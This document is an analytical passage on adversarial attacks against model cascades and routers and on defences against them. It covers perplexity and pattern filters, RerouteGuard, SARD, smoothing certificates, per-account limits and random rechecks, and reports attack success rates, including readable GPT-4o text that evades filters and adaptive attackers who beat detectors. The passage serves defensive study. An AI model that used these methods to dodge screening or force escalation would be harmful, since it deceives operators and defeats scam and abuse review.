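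In the loan experiment, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of all cases. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged, at 91.8% overall and 93.7% within the targeted group, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would notice nothing. Expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which is still low by usual standards, so a check of overall calibration might also miss the attack.

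Rabanser and colleagues propose checking calibration separately at each level of confidence. If a model is right in 94% of the cases to which it assigns 60% confidence, its confidence scores for those cases are too low. Because the lender might falsify the scores or refuse to reveal its model, the check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the auditor verify the result without seeing how the model works. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model but an estimated 333 seconds for a model that classifies faces.

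The audit works only if the auditor's test cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed audit also doesn't prove discrimination, because a model can be underconfident by accident. Applicants have even less evidence, since they get the same letter about further review whether or not the model's low confidence is genuine.

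## Defences and what they cost

Text generated by automated search to mislead a model often looks like gibberish, so the least demanding defence is to filter out strange text before it reaches the first stage.

### Filtering out strange text

Sun and colleagues tried three filters on the gold-headline cascade, whose accuracy their attack had cut from 78% to 23%. Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, raised accuracy to 42%. Checking for hand-written patterns raised it to 50%. The third filter, which counts characters per token, raised it to 41.5%. It treats a low count as suspicious because gibberish breaks up into short fragments, while a common word is usually one token of several letters.

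Stricter settings stopped more attacks but also interfered with more ordinary headlines:

| Filter | Setting | Attacks stopped | Ordinary inputs hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Loosest | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Perplexity | Strictest | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| Patterns | Loosest | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Patterns | Strictest | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | Loosest | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Characters per token | Strictest | 79.0% | 45.5% |

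At its strictest setting, the filter stops 79% of attacks but damages about 45.5% of ordinary inputs. Choosing 45.5% of all inputs at random would also stop 45.5% of attacks, so the filter's result is less impressive than it looks. If one input in 100 is an attack, then out of 10,000 inputs the filter stops 79 attacks and damages about 4,500 ordinary inputs. Headlines about gold may be an unusually hard case, because they are full of prices and abbreviations, which also have few characters per token.

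An attacker can respond by adding text that reads normally. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter against three kinds of text that push simple questions to a router's stronger model. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a router built on BERT, a small language model.

| Added text | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, prepared with access to a router's internals | 100% | 6% |
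| Gibberish, prepared by watching a router's scores | 100% | 34% |
| Readable text written by GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o wrote the readable text by summarising what complex questions have in common, so a perplexity filter had nothing to detect. Zhang and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of ordinary questions, which should have prevented false alarms. Judging by their accuracy figures, the filter still flagged about 14% of the ordinary questions in this test.

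### Adding noise and compressing images

Another defence is to disturb the input slightly, to try to break the attack while preserving the meaning. Randomised smoothing does this with random noise. Sun and colleagues added noise to the numbers that represent the attacker's added words inside the model. Accuracy under attack rose only from 23% to 29% on gold headlines, from 21% to 24% on court rulings, and from 19.5% to 22.5% on news topics. When the attack also aimed to raise costs, the noise lowered accuracy on court rulings from 57% to 45.5%. The test was easier than real use, because an operator wouldn't know which words the attacker had added.

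Liu and colleagues tested similar defences against the patterned border that forces escalation. They applied moderate JPEG compression, added faint noise, or reduced the colour depth from 8 bits to 5. Reducing the colour depth had little effect, and noise weakened the attack only when the planned escalation rate was low. Compression worked best but still didn't restore normal routing. The attacker hadn't designed the border to withstand these defences, so an attacker who planned for them would probably do better.

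An operator who knows about the border could crop it off. In these tests it covered about 14% of the image, so ordinary users would lose that much of every picture. The attacker could then use a narrower border or put the pattern elsewhere. On MMBench, with a planned escalation rate of 10%, the full-width border raised the Gemma cascade's accuracy from 74.4% to about 90%. A border a quarter as wide raised it to 88.9%, and noise spread over the whole image raised it to 86.3%.

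### A detector trained on known attacks

RerouteGuard is a detector that checks each question before the router sees it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of questions to predict whether both belong to the same class, ordinary or manipulated. The detector compares each new question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons indicate manipulation. Training on pairs made a large difference, as a version that classified each question by itself flagged more than 85% of the ordinary questions in two of the test sets.

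The detector reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0% on four open-source routers and took only 0.009 seconds per question. Meta's general-purpose safety classifiers could not replace it, because Prompt Guard flagged nearly every ordinary question and Llama Guard did no better than guessing.

The added text in the test was new, but it came from the same three attack methods as the text in the training set. The result is therefore strong evidence that the detector recognises new examples of those attacks, but little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

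Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%. At a rate of 2.5%, if one question in 100 is manipulated, the detector blocks about 248 ordinary questions for every 100 manipulated ones. People with difficult questions may be affected most. On a set of 11,421 complex questions, the detector was right 96% of the time, so it apparently blocked about 4% of the questions for which the strong model is most useful.

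Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the detector. An attacker who could see the detector's score still never succeeded, but one with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router. The first result may be too optimistic, because that attacker searched for text that looked harmless when the detector scored it alone, while in use the detector scores the text together with a question. They also did not test an adaptive version of the readable attack.

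### Training the deferral rule to resist small changes

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making the deferral rule harder to mislead. In its setting, the model and the experts are already trained, and a separate component, called the allocator here, chooses who handles each case. An attacker may alter the input by up to a small fixed amount, either to send the case to any wrong expert or to send it to a particular one, such as a partner who is paid per case. The method assumes that the alteration misleads only the allocator and that the experts answer as they would have for the original input.

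Their algorithm, SARD, trains the allocator with the loss

loss = ordinary deferral loss + ν × largest change in the score gaps

The score gaps are the differences between the allocator's scores for the available choices, and the largest change is the most that any permitted alteration can move them. A higher ν makes the routing more stable but makes the allocator less flexible in fitting ordinary cases.

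The guarantee, called consistency, is that if the allocator is flexible enough and training brings this kind of loss close to its minimum, the worst-case routing loss is also close to its minimum. The full result applies to a related loss that is hard to minimise. SARD uses a smoother upper bound on that loss, so its guarantee may still leave a gap between the worst-case routing loss and its minimum. In either case, the guarantee is about the training objective, and a particular altered input may still reach the wrong expert.

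The table compares SARD with ordinary training when the attacker tries to send inputs to any wrong expert.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | SARD, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | SARD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images (accuracy) | 72.8% | 67.0% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Finding objects in photographs (score out of 100) | 44.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| House prices (error, lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

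On CIFAR-100, SARD helped even more when the attacker tried to send every image to a deliberately weak expert. Accuracy was 64.8% with SARD and 13.4% with ordinary training.

SARD loses 5.8 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, so it improves average accuracy only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an error on an unaltered one, this break-even point falls to about 1.7%. SARD lost little or no accuracy on unaltered inputs in the other two tasks, so an operator would have to measure the loss for each application.

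SARD's threat model excludes attacks that mislead the allocator and the answering model together. This is an attacker's obvious next step, and Sun and colleagues did it with text.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Smoothing can also provide a certificate, a proof that no alteration up to a given size can move a score outside a certain range. The operator runs the first model on many noisy copies of an input and uses the average score. If the average is s, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker's alteration has size r, then

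Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ) ≤ score after the attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's values. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and r is at most 0.25. An alteration can then move an average score of 0.95 no lower than 0.87 and no higher than 0.98, so with a threshold of 0.8, no alteration of this size can force the case to escalate. Cases with averages between about 0.63 and 0.91 have no such guarantee, because an attacker might be able to push them across the threshold.

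These ranges also limit how much an attack can worsen calibration. To find the worst case, the operator gives every right answer the lowest score in its range and every wrong answer the highest. For the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, the same alterations can raise the Brier score from 0.09 to at most about 0.135. This limit holds only if the attack doesn't change the answers. It applies to the average across answers and doesn't guarantee that each score is correct.

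Certificates cover only changes below a size limit, which excludes many practical attacks. If the patterned border changed each colour value it covers by only a tenth of the brightness range, the total change would be about 29, more than 100 times the limit in this example. Rewording a message isn't a small numerical change either. Certificates also require a lot of computation. At the prices used earlier, processing 100 noisy copies costs 100 units, while sending the case straight to the large model costs 20.

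### Signals that an attacker can't move together

Using several signals should make a router harder to mislead if the signals are different enough. Zhang and colleagues had four routers vote on each question, but text prepared by watching a router's scores misled the vote on 99% of simple questions, compared with 86% for the language-model router alone. Combining confidence scores can fail for the same reason. The patterned border lowered answer-token probability, sequence likelihood and agreement together, and all three come from the same small model reading the same image.

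The evidence is better for combining components that work differently. As described earlier, Anthropic's probe and classifier let fewer attacks through together than either did alone, and a separate judge was fairly hard to mislead while the attacker had no access to it. In principle, signals from outside the input should be even harder to manipulate, because rewording a scam doesn't change the age of the sender's account or the number of earlier complaints about it. This is only an argument, and it fails if the fraudster buys an old account.

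Choosing a simpler router may not help much. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, attackers diverted 79% to 90% of the cheap model's questions when the router was the kind that Lin and colleagues had found most robust. That router also took 8 seconds to route a question, compared with 0.04 seconds for the BERT router.

Keeping scores secret offers some protection. On the same mathematics problems, attackers who could see a router's scores diverted 86% to 99% of the cheap model's questions, depending on the router, while those who couldn't diverted 41% to 90%. The two groups used different attack methods, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. But the attackers without scores chose their example questions with the help of the same four routers, so a real outsider might do worse. Hiding the type of score is less useful, because the patterned border works even if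 the attacker doesn't know the type.

Withholding scores has almost no downside for the operator, but it leaves honest users with less information about why they got a weaker answer or a delay. An operator can reduce this problem by explaining the general routing rule and keeping only the individual scores private.

### Limits and monitoring for each account

A service can limit how many escalations each account gets. If a medical advice service can afford 1,000 escalations a day and allows 20 per account, an attacker needs 50 accounts to use them all. The service can also adjust each user's threshold until about the same share of everyone's questions goes to the large model. A customer who alters every question then gets no more escalations than anyone else.

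These limits are supported by argument rather than tests, and they have clear drawbacks. A user whose questions really are difficult reaches the limit while still needing the large model. A new account has no history to base a threshold on, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts. Escalating at most a fixed share of each user's messages would be a serious mistake in a screening cascade, because if all of a fraudster's messages are scams, escalating only 15% of them lets the rest through.

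Sun and colleagues advise operators to monitor for abnormal escalation patterns, but they didn't test this. An attack on one headline in 100 would hardly show in the overall escalation rate, but an account that submits 50 altered headlines is easier to notice. At the rates measured in the gold-headline cascade, about 10 or 11 of its headlines would be escalated instead of the expected 27 or 28, a difference of nearly five standard deviations.

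An attacker can hide a low escalation rate by mixing in ordinary headlines or using more accounts. An honest user with unusually easy questions also has a low rate, so an unusual rate is a better reason to check some of the account's cases than to close the account.

### Random second looks as a deterrent

Random second looks, described earlier as a way to estimate missed cases, may also deter people from trying to avoid review. If a service rechecks 2% of the messages it clears, someone who gets 50 scams past the first stage has at least one of them rechecked with probability

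1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The sender can't lower this probability by rewording the scams, because the choice doesn't depend on a message's content or score. The operator must make the choice unpredictable and prevent senders from resubmitting a message until it isn't chosen.

The table shows how the chance and the cost change with the rate. The cost assumes the same prices and escalation rate as before.

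| Share rechecked | At least one of 10 attempts | At least one of 50 attempts | Added cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 0.34 units |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 0.85 units |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 1.70 units |

If the second stage recognises only 70% of the scams it rechecks, the chance of catching at least one of 50 falls from 64% to about 51%. The chance could be much lower if the second stage tends to miss the same scams as the first. Human reviewers might recognise more scams, but they would have to read innocent people's private messages.

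The calculation also holds only if the service can link all 50 attempts to one sender. If the fraudster uses 50 accounts that the service can't link, each account has only a 2% chance of a recheck. On average, the service rechecks one scam and can close the account that sent it, while the other 49 accounts continue.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty. With a 2% rate and 70% recognition, each attempt has a 1.4% chance of being caught. If the only penalty is losing a $50 account, the expected loss is 70 cents per attempt, so a scam that earns more than that on average is still worth sending. A company that values its account at $100,000 faces an expected loss of $1,400 per attempt, which gives it a much stronger reason to follow the rules.

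Random checks are a poor defence when a single success does great harm. Someone who needs only one answer to a dangerous question has a 98% chance of avoiding a recheck on the first attempt, and a recheck after the answer is delivered comes too late. The deterrent effect is only inferred from these probabilities, since the experiments on cascades didn't measure whether random checks change anyone's behaviour.

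### Why the two defensive aims conflict

An operator worried about missing harm can escalate whenever signals disagree. Suppose a cascade has two signals, and an attacker can mislead each one in half of all attempts, independently of the other.

| Rule | Success at suppressing escalation | Success at forcing escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate if either signal says so | 25% | 75% |
| Escalate only if both say so | 75% | 25% |

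When a cascade escalates on disagreement between two signals, an attacker has to mislead both to avoid review but only one to force it. This rule also escalates more ordinary cases. If each signal alone would escalate 15% of them and the two are independent, the cascade escalates about 28%, which raises the average cost from 4 units to 6.55.

Lowering the threshold of a screening cascade creates the same conflict. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 20 scams, suppose reviewers can read 250.

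| Threshold | Scams missed | Reviews used | Decoys needed to fill the remaining capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 200 | 50 |

At the lowest threshold, 0.3, the service misses only one scam, but an attacker needs only a quarter as many decoys to fill the reviewers' time as at the highest, 0.7. Each decoy is also easier to make because it has to score only 0.3. The service can avoid this by hiring reviewers in proportion to its normal workload, but it then needs four times as many at 0.3 as at 0.7.

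An operator who detects manipulation still faces the conflict when deciding what to do with a flagged question. Sending it to the strong model gives a customer who forced escalation what they wanted. Sending it to the weak model lets someone who prefers that model reach it by adding suspicious text. RerouteGuard blocks the question, but Zhang and colleagues also consider attackers who intercept other people's questions and add text to them. Such an attacker could cause RerouteGuard to block an honest user's questions.

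How readily a screening service should escalate depends on the second stage. If that stage is a model with plenty of capacity, needless escalations mostly cost money, so the service can escalate readily. If it is a team of reviewers, the service can put a cheaper model in front of them to remove decoys, and limit how many items each account can have in the queue. The extra model can miss scams, and it gives attackers another component to manipulate.
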